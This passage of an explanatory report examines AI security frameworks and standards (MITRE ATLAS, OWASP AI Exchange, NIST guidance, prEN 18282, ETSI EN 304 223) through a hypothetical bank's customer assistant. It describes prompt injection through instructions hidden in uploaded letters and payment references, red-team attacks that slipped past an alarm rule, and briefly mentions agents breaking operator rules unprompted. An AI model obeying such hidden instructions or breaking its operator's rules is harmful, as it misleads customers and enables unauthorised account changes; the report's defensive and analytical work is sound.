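The bank may not know at first which category it is dealing with. If the assistant gives a customer the wrong repayment date, the cause could be a hidden instruction or an ordinary mistake. Megas and colleagues note that AI weaknesses tend to be harder to verify and diagnose than those of other systems. The plan should therefore treat an unexplained, harmful answer as a possible attack until someone has checked what the model read. An AI guide can help most by explaining how to do this check, including which prompts, documents and model versions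 to save.

NIST plans separate work on each category. The workshop also covered existing guides, including one from the investment firm In-Q-Tel and one from Japan's AI Safety Institute. In its November report on the workshop, NIST listed an update of SP 800-61 as future work. It also wants to clarify what model developers, deployers and users must each do in an incident. That would help the bank, which has the chat log but may need the supplier to explain why the model followed the instructions in the letter.

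*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the newest official guide, contains ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It covers agents that break their operator's rules without anyone instructing them to. A hijacked assistant is following an attacker's instructions, so the guide does not treat prompt injection, the bank's main threat, as the primary cause of such an incident and covers it only indirectly. Several of the practices would still suit the bank, such as building a way to stop an agent quickly and rehearsing its use.

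### Feeding red-team results back

Before release, and regularly afterwards, the red team tries to beat the controls. It should be free to change its approach after each failure.

Suppose the testers make 1,000 attempts, and 60 get the model to request a forbidden change. The account tool refuses all 60, but the alarm goes off for only 45. A report that counted only successful thefts would show a perfect result. The full figures show that the model fails 6% of the time, the tool blocked every forbidden request in this test, and the bank would not have noticed a quarter of them.

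The blue team then looks at the 15 attacks that raised no alarm. It may find that they all used payment references, which the alarm rule missed because it covered only uploaded documents. The team corrects the rule, updates the row in the table and adds the 15 attacks to the tests that developers run before every release. If an attack doesn't match any row, the team adds one. If a technique is missing from ATLAS, the team can list it under a name the bank chooses, and the bank can propose it to MITRE.

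These repeated tests catch old mistakes that return after an update. They reveal little about new attacks, so the red team also needs time to look for those.

### Likelihood, remaining risk and the decision to switch off

The team cannot look up how likely an attack is, and the maturity ratings in ATLAS are only a rough guide. Suppose the bank expects 200 serious attempts a year and limits each payment through the assistant to €500. If 0.3% of attempts succeed, the expected loss is 200 × 0.003 × €500, or €300 a year. If attackers adapt and half succeed, it is €50,000. The bank may have no good evidence for choosing between the two figures.

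The bank controls only one number in this calculation, the limit on payments. Raising it to €5,000 would multiply the loss by ten at either success rate. So a team that can't estimate likelihood well can still compare designs by the worst damage each allows. The calculation leaves out leaked data and lost trust, which are harder to express in euros.

Someone also has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. In its overlay outline, NIST expects an organisation to keep a predictive model out of use until it meets certain quality measures, but lets the organisation choose those measures. At the bank, a manager who answers for customers' losses should make this choice, because the developers want to release the assistant, while the security team gets the blame for an attack and little credit for a useful product.

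Deciding when to switch the assistant off is easier before an attack than during one. If switching it off costs €2,000 an hour in extra telephone staff, and a real attack could cost €40,000 an hour, the bank should switch it off once the chance that the attack is real exceeds 5%. Both amounts are guesses, but they suggest that the bank should act well before it is certain.

The bank can also shut down the assistant in stages. Making the account tool read-only stops unauthorised changes but still lets customers ask questions. Blocking uploads and payment references removes the main routes for hidden instructions. Closing the chat altogether is necessary if the assistant is leaking data or giving customers dangerous advice, but it is practical only if there are enough employees to answer the telephone.

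## How much of the threat the frameworks cover, and who uses them

The bank's threat model can only include attacks its team has heard of, and the team gets most of its list from the public catalogues. If ATLAS omits a common attack, the bank may never consider it. Researchers have tried to measure such gaps, but there is less evidence on how many organisations use the catalogues, and less still on whether using them makes a system safer.

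### What one study found missing from ATLAS

In December 2025 Foundjem and colleagues, funded by Canadian research bodies, compared ATLAS with other sources of known attacks. They collected 93 threats: 26 case studies from ATLAS, 12 attacks from the AI Incident Database and 55 threats from the research literature. They also searched about 850 public code repositories for reported software flaws.

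The researchers began their literature review with 14 well-known papers on attacks. They then used a language model to expand a short phrase into a detailed search query, which found 4,820 articles, and took a random sample of 300. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the attack methods, the weaknesses these methods exploit, and the stage of a model's life at which the attacks occur.

The researchers list 26 attacks that ATLAS had not documented, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 14 from the papers they started with. The paper's conclusion gives the number as 32.

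Most of the missing attacks seem to be examples of methods that ATLAS already covered. The paper counts 17 techniques as new, but its table of missing attacks uses names that were already in ATLAS, such as Craft Adversarial Data and Valid Accounts. A defender who went through every ATLAS technique would have seen these methods, though not these particular cases.

The way the researchers chose incidents also made new methods hard to find. A keyword search of the AI Incident Database returned 254 results. They kept only the 18 that matched a technique in ATLAS or ATT&CK, and removing duplicates left 12. Many of the other 236 may have been irrelevant, since news stories use the word "attack" loosely. But the researchers would also have discarded any incident that used a method unknown to MITRE.

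MITRE would have had good reason to leave out some of the 12 incidents. The 2016 theft of $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund run by software on a blockchain, had nothing to do with machine learning. In another incident, criminals used AI to clone a company director's voice and deceive people into handing over $35 million, but they did not attack a model.

Using a language model to extract the attacks adds more uncertainty. Foundjem and colleagues tested their system on a related task, sorting software flaws into eight classes of threat. On 200 flaws that people had labelled, its score rose from 0.71 to 0.87 out of 1 after GPT-4o reconsidered the uncertain cases. The score combines how many labels were right with how many flaws of each class the system found. That result is weak evidence of how accurately GPT-4o handled the 300 articles, where it could have missed or invented attacks.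 Some of the paper's labels also look wrong. For example, it gives model extraction the ATLAS code EXF-T1041, but ATLAS technique codes begin with AML.T.

The comparison was also out of date when it appeared. Foundjem and colleagues used a version of ATLAS with 52 techniques. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a study of which AI threats insurers cover, counts 84 in the November 2025 version. The comparison by Foundjem and colleagues is therefore good evidence that ATLAS lacked published examples, but weak evidence about which methods it lacks today.

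### Ordinary flaws in AI projects

The search of code repositories is easier to check because it relies on CVE numbers. Foundjem and colleagues confirmed 834 flaws in 86 repositories. About 18 of the 91 affected software components accounted for 673 of the flaws, or 81%. A company could remove a large share of these flaws by keeping a few widely used components up to date. The search could not find weaknesses without a CVE number, so it doesn't measure how common prompt injection is.

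*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) examined security issues that developers of AI projects reported. The most common was incompatibility between software components when a program runs. Developers also often used pickle, a Python file format that can run hidden code when someone opens a file. The study found that existing frameworks, including AVID and OWASP's list for language model applications, did not cover many of the reported problems.

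An incompatible component is mainly a reliability problem, so a catalogue of attacks can reasonably leave it out, but it affects security if it stops a team from installing an update. The study also found that OWASP's advice to vet data and models before use is hard to follow because developers often cannot see how a supplier made them.

### Gaps in official AI standards

Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, looked for weaknesses in three official documents on responsible AI: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a risk toolkit from the British data protection authority, and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. Five researchers went through each document line by line, and four industry experts checked the results. The researchers recorded a concern wherever following the text as written could weaken security or expose sensitive data.

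The researchers found 136 concerns and rated how likely each was to cause harm, from 1 to 5, and how severe the harm would be, from 1 to 4. They used the ratings to calculate several scores. By their measure, the NIST framework left 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed, and the British toolkit left 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved. The EU list scored worst on an index of exposure to attack. The main causes were instructions that lacked necessary steps and too little guidance on how to carry them out.

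These percentages are shares of the problems the researchers found, not of all possible attacks on AI, so a framework that leaves 69% of those problems open does not leave a bank exposed to 69% of attacks. The percentages are also given to two decimal places, which is more precise than nine people's judgement can support. The researchers agreed closely on what counted as a concern, with scores of 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but people with similar training can make the same mistakes.

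Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that the British and EU documents were meant to protect rights and promote trustworthy AI, not to set strict security controls. They criticise organisations that use such documents as security guides. They also cite an earlier audit that found 148 issues in three digital compliance standards, so vague instructions are not limited to AI. The study did not assess ATLAS, the OWASP lists or NIST's attack taxonomy, all of which describe attacks in far more detail.

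### Cisco's criticisms of ATLAS

The network equipment company Cisco publishes its own catalogue, with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, compare it with ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists on seven points. Cisco's framework gets a "yes" on all seven. ATLAS gets one "yes", for AI security, and "partial" for its coverage of a system's life and supply chain. It gets "no" on the other four:

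- harmful content, such as toxic or deceptive answers
- systems with several agents or with tools
- several kinds of data, such as images, audio and text
- bringing all these risks together in one framework

Cisco sells AI security products and chose the points of comparison, so a perfect score for its own catalogue means little. Two of the "no" ratings are hard to defend. MITRE had added a batch of techniques for agents, including one on misusing their tools, three months before Cisco's report. The Chinese tax fraud in ATLAS involved photos and fake video, not text.

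The rating for harmful content is accurate, but ATLAS was never meant to cover such content, which a chatbot can produce without anyone attacking it. Chang and colleagues argue that harmful content and security belong together because attackers combine the two, for example by getting round a content filter and stealing training data in the same attack. Their catalogue therefore includes 25 categories of harmful content, which would suit a company where one team handles both problems. A bank's security staff might prefer a shorter list, since other employees probably check whether the assistant's answers are polite and accurate.

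### Early studies of practitioners

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2020) interviewed 28 organisations and found that most were not equipped to protect their machine learning systems, detect attacks on them or respond. Kumar and colleagues worked at Microsoft, which released the forerunner of ATLAS with MITRE the same year. Eidson cites a 2020 Microsoft figure of 89%, which probably comes from these interviews because it matches 25 of 28. As a percentage, it could be mistaken for the result of a much larger survey.

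Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever seen someone circumvent an AI system. Twenty-four of them, or 17.3%, said yes. The researchers then read their descriptions:

| What the respondent described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
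| An ordinary attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five respondents, or 3.6%, clearly described an AI-specific attack. Two of the three evasion cases were errors by self-driving cars, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Without those two, the share falls to 2.2%. If all nine unclear answers were AI-specific attacks, it would rise from 3.6% to 10%, still well below the 17.3% that would have made a badly misleading headline.

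In one of the poisoning cases, workers who labeled training data at a partner company sabotaged the labels because they feared that automation would replace them. A bank that protects its data only against hackers would miss sabotage from inside its supply chain.

The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online communities. Nine people they approached declined because they felt they knew too little or found the subject irrelevant. Only 29% of the respondents said they knew about attacks on machine learning, so others may have seen one without recognising it. Grosse and colleagues also found that people who knew more about the subject worried more about individual attacks.

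*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that concern may also have been low because companies gave outsiders little access to their models, leaving few opportunities to attack. Attackers may still have few opportunities against the bank's loan scorer, which applicants reach only through a form, but they have more against the customer assistant, which reads whatever people upload.

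### Recent surveys

Companies that sell security products or services ran or paid for the main surveys described below. Cisco's figure comes from its own research. IBM sponsored the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, for which the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations. Sygnia, which investigates cyberattacks for clients, surveyed 600 senior IT and security leaders. The Hacker News' *How to Secure Enterprise AI* (2026) reports Sygnia's results and also promotes its guide to the subject. The article takes the last two figures in the table from other sources.

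| Result | Whom it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29% say they are fully equipped against AI threats | Companies | Cisco |
| 13% had a breach of an AI model or application | Organisations that had suffered a data breach | IBM |
| 73% say their organisation would not be fully ready for a major cyberattack tomorrow | IT security decision makers | Sygnia |
| 38% have a comprehensive AI policy | Organisations | Cited by The Hacker News |
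| 67% believe unapproved AI tools have already caused a breach | Executives | Cited by The Hacker News |

The questions differ too much for the results to be combined. An "AI threat" can be an attack on a company's model or a fake email that a criminal wrote with a chatbot. Sygnia's 73% figure concerns cyberattacks in general. Few careful managers would call themselves "fully ready" for any threat, so the wording probably produced part of the alarming result.

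The 67% figure measures what respondents believe. A typical breach through an unapproved tool might be an employee pasting customer records into a public chatbot, which is a leak but not an attack on a model. IBM's 13% figure is the most relevant, but every organisation in its sample had suffered some kind of breach, so the share among all organisations is presumably lower. A breach of an AI application can also start with a stolen password.

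The sponsors' interests influence which questions the surveys include and which results appear in the press release, though they do not make the answers false. A company that sells incident response, for example, has little reason to publish a survey showing that most of its potential customers are well prepared.

None of these figures shows how many organisations use ATLAS, an OWASP list or NIST's taxonomy. Even asking organisations directly might not give a reliable count, because one respondent might say yes after reading the OWASP list once, and another only after building a full threat model. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to check compliance with AI security standards.

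### Known attacks on deployed systems

The real attacks on public record are less exotic than those in the research literature. People have worn masks to pass identity checks, fed prepared video to a face-recognition service and cropped images to get past a phishing detector. One practitioner told Grosse and colleagues about seeing users post different comments to find out what set off an abuse filter, then share what they learned. All these are forms of evasion, and none requires knowing the model's parameters.

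Other attacks target the software around a model. The ATLAS cases that Foundjem and colleagues studied include ShadowRay, in which attackers broke into servers running Ray, a program that spreads machine learning work over many computers. In another case, attackers compromised a component that PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, downloaded automatically. In both cases, the attackers could steal data or passwords without fooling a model.

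Some cases would be hard to classify even with a full account of them. Suppose thieves hijack a company's AI tool as one step in a long robbery. The hijacking would be an AI-specific attack if they hid instructions in text that the tool's model reads, but not if they logged in with a stolen password. If the thieves also needed the other steps, it would be wrong to count the whole loss as the cost of an attack on AI.

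Nobody knows how many attacks go unreported. Victims have reasons to keep quiet, and one person declined to answer in Grosse and colleagues' survey because of confidentiality. Others do not know they have been attacked, and several practitioners in the survey could not tell an attack from an ordinary error.

The small overlap between databases is another sign that much is missing from them. Of the 18 relevant records that Foundjem and colleagues found in the AI Incident Database, at most six described attacks already in ATLAS. Two nearly complete collections would share far more. This is one reason the researchers want regulators to require disclosure.

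Counts can also be too high. Madhavan and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database for an increase of 55 AI-related security breaches in 2023. But that database depends mostly on news reports, and journalists wrote much more about AI after chatbots became popular. An increase in its records could reflect more attacks, more AI systems or more press coverage. Calculating a reliable attack rate would require counting the systems in use as well as the incidents.

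### Whether using a framework reduces successful attacks

None of these studies compares organisations that use a framework with similar ones that do not, so they cannot show that ATLAS or an OWASP list reduces successful attacks. Madhavan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the assumption that compliance ensures protection "has not been fully tested".

A trial by Foundjem and colleagues comes closest to testing the ATLAS catalogue, but it tested only a severity score built partly on ATLAS data. For two weeks, 16 analysts at an independent security centre received alerts sorted by this score. Across 412 incidents, the average time before someone acted fell from 37 to 28 minutes, with no significant change in false alarms. Faster action could limit the damage from an attack, but the trial did not measure damage or how many attacks succeeded.

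The same researchers also simulated an attack on a text classifier. Limiting the rate of queries and retraining the model reduced the attack's success from 27% to 4%. This supports those two defences, which a company could adopt without using ATLAS. The 27% also may not be a success rate, since the paper first gives it as the relative fall in the model's accuracy score.

Simply comparing ATLAS users with non-users would be misleading. Grosse and colleagues found that organisations that had experienced or expected attacks had more defences in place. If such organisations also adopt frameworks more often, ATLAS users could have suffered more attacks than non-users, even if ATLAS helped them.

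IBM's report has a similar problem. Of the organisations that had a breach of an AI model or application, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI. Without a figure for organisations that had no such breach, this is little evidence that the controls work. If 97% of those organisations also lacked them, the controls would have made no difference. Access control is still sensible for other reasons.

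A better study would recruit companies that plan to release an assistant and randomly assign half of them to get help building a threat model from ATLAS. The other half would get the same number of hours of general security advice, so that extra attention alone could not explain any difference. The researchers would have to check what each company actually did, which is difficult without agreed audit methods. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) points out that guidance from NIST and the NCSC contains no mechanism for turning evidence into reproducible results. Two assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same company had followed the guidance. The paper makes this criticism while promoting its own solution, a set of fixed rules for assessment.

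A study that waited for real attacks would have to be very large. Suppose 5% of companies without the framework suffer a successful AI-specific attack in a year, and the framework cuts that to 2.5%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 900 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need every company to notice its attacks and report them honestly.

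Red teams could answer the question with far fewer companies. If testers broke into 40% of the systems in one group and 20% in the other, about 80 companies per group would be enough. The testers should not know which group a company belongs to. They also should not choose their attacks from ATLAS, because that would favour companies that had used it to prepare. The attacks should suit each business, because Srivastava and colleagues warn against comparing different applications by attack success rate alone.

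Even then, the result would describe only the attacks that the testers tried. *On AI Security*, a post on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes a report arguing that benchmarks cannot measure security. According to the report, software engineers faced the same problem and, over 30 years, moved from testing finished programs to judging how companies build them. Judging the process is easier than counting attacks, but someone still has to show that companies with a better process suffer fewer attacks.

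Insurers may eventually have the best data for judging the frameworks, because they can compare the controls their customers report with the claims they later pay. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* sorts AI threats by whether named insurance products explicitly cover them, exclude them or do not mention them. Where a policy does not mention AI, an insurer could record a hijacked assistant as an ordinary cyber loss, which would make the claim useless for judging a framework. To prevent this, insurers would have to record whether an attack worked through a model and which framework, if any, the customer had used.

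## How community guidance enters formal security standards

Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight even if nobody has shown that it reduces attacks. A standards committee can write it into a formal standard, and the European Union can then give a legal advantage to companies that follow that standard. The OWASP AI Exchange, the long guide that pairs threats with controls, is taking this route through the draft standard prEN 18282. The UK government took its code of practice to a different standards body, and the resulting standard has no special standing under the AI Act.

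### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC are private associations of standards bodies from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. CENELEC handles electrical technology and CEN most other fields. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. In 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the future AI Act, and it amended the request in 2025.

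The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends a request to the standards bodies.
2. A working group of JTC 21 writes a draft. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they neither write the text nor vote.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry. Anyone can comment through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote.
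4. JTC 21 deals with the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request.
6. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal.

A provider that follows the standard gains the presumption of compliance only after the Commission cites the standard. The Commission had cited no standard for the AI Act when it replied in February 2026. A member state or the European Parliament can object that a cited standard falls short, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

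The Commission's checklist for the fifth step requires that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices, that its tests be reproducible, and that its requirements concern the product rather than the company's skills or resources. The reproducibility requirement will be hard to meet with red-team results.

A well-known standard can also fail the check because it was written for another purpose. The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, could be used to meet the AI Act's rules on quality management. It found the standard unsuitable, mainly because "risk" has a different meaning there than in the Act.

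### What prEN 18282 contains

CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is the enquiry draft, about 55 pages long, of prEN 18282, the standard meant to support the cybersecurity duty in Article 15. Under the draft, a provider first describes where and how the system operates and lists its assets. The provider then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks matter, chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. A bank's threat model for its customer assistant would follow much the same order.

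The longest chapter goes through the five items on Article 15's list, from data poisoning to model flaws. For each, it groups the measures under "prevent", "detect", "respond", "resolve" and "control", which are also the article's words.

The definitions settle some questions that the Act leaves open. The draft defines confidentiality attacks to include model extraction and membership inference, so the standard would cover a fraud ring that copies the bank's loan scorer. It also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which Article 15 does not name, and has a short clause on threats to generative models.

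The definition of "adversarial example" is too narrow because it covers only inputs in which a small change makes the system behave very differently. It leaves out an attack in which an applicant moves €20,000 from one type of debt to another, because that change is not small. The draft's definition of model evasion has no such limit and would cover this attack, but a tester who looked only for small changes could miss it.

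The draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting the servers. Because some methods are immature, a provider may use another measure if a technique is not reasonably attainable, and justify that measure in the technical documentation. This avoids making a weak defence compulsory, as a statute might, but it lets the provider be the first to judge its own system.

CEN and CENELEC state that the document offers "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. The clause on acceptance criteria for tests shares a single page with parts of four others, so it can hardly contain pass marks for loan-scoring systems, medical scanners and recruitment software. Providers will probably have to set and justify their own pass marks.

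If Article 15 covers the loan scorer, the bank could use the finished standard to show that it complies. Under the draft, providers can also apply the standard to systems that are not high-risk, such as the customer assistant. The bank might learn something useful from doing so, but it would gain no presumption of compliance, because Article 15 does not cover the assistant.

### A late draft and a shorter procedure

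| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | The project formally begins |
| February 2025 | An early draft goes out for consultation, and the Commission reviews all the AI Act drafts |
| 27 August 2025 | Due date for the enquiry stage |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt measures to speed up the AI standards |
| 7 May 2026 | The draft goes to enquiry |
| Mid-May to mid-July 2026 | National bodies collect public comments |
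| 12 January 2027 | Forecast publication |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 begins to apply to Annex III uses |

The start date comes from *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the project page of DIN, the German standards body. The enquiry and publication dates come from the catalogue entry for the CEN and CENELEC draft. By these dates, the draft reached the enquiry more than eight months late.

The Commission's February 2025 review of the draft AI Act standards helps explain the delay. It found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and the way they fitted together. These findings concerned the drafts as a group, so they do not show how good the cybersecurity draft was.

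In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A standard could also skip the formal vote if its enquiry ended in a positive vote. JTC 21 would then deal with the comments in the next version, which it would start work on as soon as the standard was published.

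National bodies vote during the enquiry, so countries have still approved a standard that skips the formal vote. However, skipping it means CEN and CENELEC may publish a standard with errors that reviewers have already pointed out. A company could design its system around such an error and have to change it a year or two later.

CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, but they now plan to make direct publication the normal route from early 2027, according to their *Improving the EN Development Process*. The permanent version has stricter conditions. The committee must consider all the comments before direct publication, and if it makes technical changes, the draft must still go to a formal vote.

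The later stages can move quickly, as they did for prEN 18286, the quality management standard for the AI Act. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to the newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* by adamleonsmith. A factsheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists the standard as published in 2026 and prEN 18282 as still under development.

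The catalogue entry for prEN 18282 still lists the enquiry as the current stage and gives no vote result. The forecast of January 2027 is later than the target of late 2026. If CEN and CENELEC meet that forecast, the Commission will have less than eleven months to assess and cite the standard before Article 15 begins to apply, and providers will want some of that time to adapt their systems.

As a fallback, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules and also give a presumption of compliance. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It could also issue guidance to fill gaps left by late standards.

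### What OWASP contributed

OWASP says that the AI Exchange "shaped" both the draft standard for the AI Act and ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard with guidance on security threats to AI systems. OWASP calls its relationship with the official bodies a "partnership with formal standards". Such partnerships are usually liaisons, which allow an outside organisation to send experts and comments but not to vote. According to the newsletter article on the quality management draft, 17 organisations have partner or liaison status in JTC 21.

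The most detailed account is *OWASP's role in standardization*, a message to OWASP's board from the founder of the AI Exchange, van der Veer (2025). He wrote that OWASP had contributed the Exchange's security framework to both standards. The working group had approved the European text, which went to the Commission and the member countries for consultation on 7 February 2025. He proposed a press release with the message that OWASP's practitioners kept standards practical and fair.

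Other documents confirm that OWASP had the opportunity to influence the text. The SANS Institute describes Rob van der Veer as co-editor of the AI Act security standard. *Advancing AI Security Together*, a press release from his employer, Software Improvement Group, says he was already a member of the European working group when OWASP launched the Exchange. An editor puts a group's decisions into words and so has considerable influence, but not the final say.

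The timing also fits OWASP's account. The working group approved a draft only four months after the project formally began, which would have been easier with an existing text to build on. But the group was older than the project, so its members may have written much of the draft themselves before October 2024.

It is harder to establish how much of OWASP's text remains in the enquiry draft, which went out fifteen months after van der Veer's message. The Commission had asked for improvements in between. The draft's main chapter follows the order of Article 15, while the AI Exchange groups threats by where the attacker gets in, so any borrowed material is more likely to be in the individual measures than in the structure.

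The draft's foreword, introduction and definitions do not mention OWASP. The omission is weak evidence against OWASP's claim, because standards rarely credit individual contributors and the Exchange lets anyone reuse its text without acknowledgement. CEN and CENELEC also keep working documents confidential, so outsiders cannot trace a paragraph to its author.

The European draft adapts its definition of data poisoning from ISO/IEC 27090 and extends it to data that a system retrieves while in use. If OWASP helped to write ISO/IEC 27090, some of its work may have reached the European draft indirectly. In May 2026 the European draft still cited ISO/IEC 27090 as a Draft International Standard, a stage at which national bodies can ask for changes.

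OWASP's volunteers also took part in the latest round. OWASP credits 17 people with reviewing the AI Act standard in summer 2026. Nine are in the United States and five in the EU, and their employers include OpenAI and the banks BNP Paribas and UBS. If the standard skips the formal vote under the measures of October 2025, their comments will not be addressed until the second edition.

The AI Exchange grew partly out of company work. According to the press release, it benefited from a threat model by Software Improvement Group, a Dutch company that assesses software. Companies can legitimately contribute what they know, and both OWASP and JTC 21 depend on it. But the same person leads the Exchange and co-edits the standard, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that two independent groups had reached the same conclusion.

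### The British code and ETSI EN 304 223

The UK government's voluntary code on AI security took a shorter route. Its 13 principles fall into five stages of a system's life.

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | Make staff aware of AI threats; design for security as well as performance; assess threats and manage risks; make people responsible for the system |
| Development | Track and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test the system |
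| Deployment | Inform users and other affected people |
| Maintenance | Supply updates and other fixes; monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models safely |

Each principle has more detailed provisions. "Shall" marks what an organisation must do to claim that it follows the code, and "should" marks a recommendation. For example, developers have to treat a major update as a new version of the model and test it again. An AI system that works with other systems should receive only the permissions it needs, which would limit what the bank's assistant can do with accounts.

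John Sotiropoulos, who co-led OWASP's list for agents, wrote the government's guide to implementing the code. OWASP's list of contributors describes him as a former liaison between the AI Exchange and several institutes. The guide refers readers to community material, including ATLAS and the OWASP lists, for details that the principles leave out.

The British government had planned from the start to take the code to ETSI, one of the EU's three recognised standards bodies. In April 2025 ETSI published it, with some changes, as the technical specification TS 104 223, which needed only the approval of the responsible ETSI committee. ETSI then submitted the text to the national standards bodies, which approved it as a full European standard, EN 304 223. ETSI announced the standard in January 2026, a year after the British code appeared.

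The letters "EN" mean that national standards bodies have approved a standard and will adopt it in their own countries, but an EN is not necessarily a harmonised standard for a particular law. Under EU law, a harmonised standard is a European standard adopted at the European Commission's request, and the Commission addressed its request on the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI. The Commission has not assessed EN 304 223 against Article 15 or cited it for the AI Act, so a provider that follows it gains no presumption of compliance.

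The contents of EN 304 223 also match the law poorly. The standard sets a baseline for AI systems in general, from chatbots to medical software, while Article 15 requires protection appropriate to the risks of a high-risk system. The Commission would have to decide whether a general baseline is enough, and its decision on ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that good intentions and wide support would not persuade it.

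A provider can still use EN 304 223 as part of its evidence that a high-risk system is secure, but it has to explain how each measure meets Article 15. For the bank's assistant, the missing presumption makes no difference. The ETSI standard may even be the better choice, since it was written for ordinary AI systems and sets separate duties for developers and for the organisations that operate a system.

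### Price and speed

The AI Exchange is free, while the German edition of the prEN 18282 draft costs at least €149.80, according to DIN. A bank can easily afford that, but a small developer may have to buy several standards that refer to one another. Standards bodies can give their standards away, as ETSI does.

EU law now gives the public some access to the paid standards. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org, that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards on request, but it considers that the ruling covers a standard only after it has been cited. On that reading, the ruling would not help someone who wants to read a draft and comment on it.

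Formal standards also change slowly. OWASP can add a newly discovered attack to the AI Exchange in days. If prEN 18282 is published in January 2027, it will have taken 27 months from its formal start, and a second edition will again need an enquiry, an assessment and a citation. The draft lets providers use alternative measures, which gives them some room to keep up with new attacks in the meantime.

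### Who has time for the committees

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the standards for the AI Act. It argued that big technology companies dominated JTC 21 and objected that the committee's members and minutes were not public. It wanted experts to disclose their employers and consultants to disclose their clients.

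The Commission replied with a survey by JTC 21's own group on inclusiveness. Civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts, which counts against the claim that companies have a majority. But the survey combined four very different groups, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. A headcount also does not show who wrote the drafts or attended every meeting.

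The Commission could not check the figures itself. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. OWASP's contributor page, by contrast, lists 83 people, with employers for most and contributions for nearly all.

The Commission also defended the companies' role, arguing that writing technical requirements takes people who know how AI systems work and that companies are the main users of the finished standards. It added that strict conflict-of-interest rules, like those for its own expert groups, would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a good argument against excluding companies, but it doesn't justify leaving them unnamed.

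Lack of time is probably a bigger obstacle than lack of formal rights. A large company can pay someone to follow a committee for years, while a volunteer has to fit the meetings around a job. The EU gives grants to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests. One of them, the trade union confederation ETUC, receives an average of about €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, not only AI. The Commission acknowledges that the length of the process and the cost of taking part still make it hard for these groups to participate.

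A public enquiry lets people with less time comment, but few may do so. The Lithuanian page for the draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists no comments, though Lithuanian experts may have commented by other means, and larger countries probably collected more. A community project can help by dividing the work of reading a long technical draft, as OWASP's 17 reviewers did.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, accountable and that it meaningfully reviews their standards. She nevertheless suggested ways the Commission could encourage the two bodies to work more openly, though these suggestions do not bind them.

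### What a provider gains

For a provider, the main benefit is legal certainty. If the bank can show that it followed a harmonised standard, the authority would have to explain why that was not enough. Without a standard, the bank would have to persuade its supervisor that the loan scorer's protection is "appropriate", and two supervisors might disagree. A fixed edition also gives both sides the same text, unlike a website that changes every week.

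The review should improve the guidance. National bodies, companies and public-interest groups can challenge the text, and the Commission checks it against the law. An open project such as the AI Exchange also invites corrections, but nobody has to answer them or vote on the result. More reviewers do not guarantee better security, though, because a committee can settle on vague wording when its members cannot agree on a firm requirement.

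The bank can follow the standard for the presumption of compliance and the AI Exchange for newer attacks, but it may get no legal benefit from the extra work. If the AI Exchange describes a new attack that the cited edition of the standard omits, a competitor that follows only the standard is still presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, unless the Commission restricts or withdraws the citation.

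## How voluntary frameworks can become obligations through purchasing, courts and supervisors

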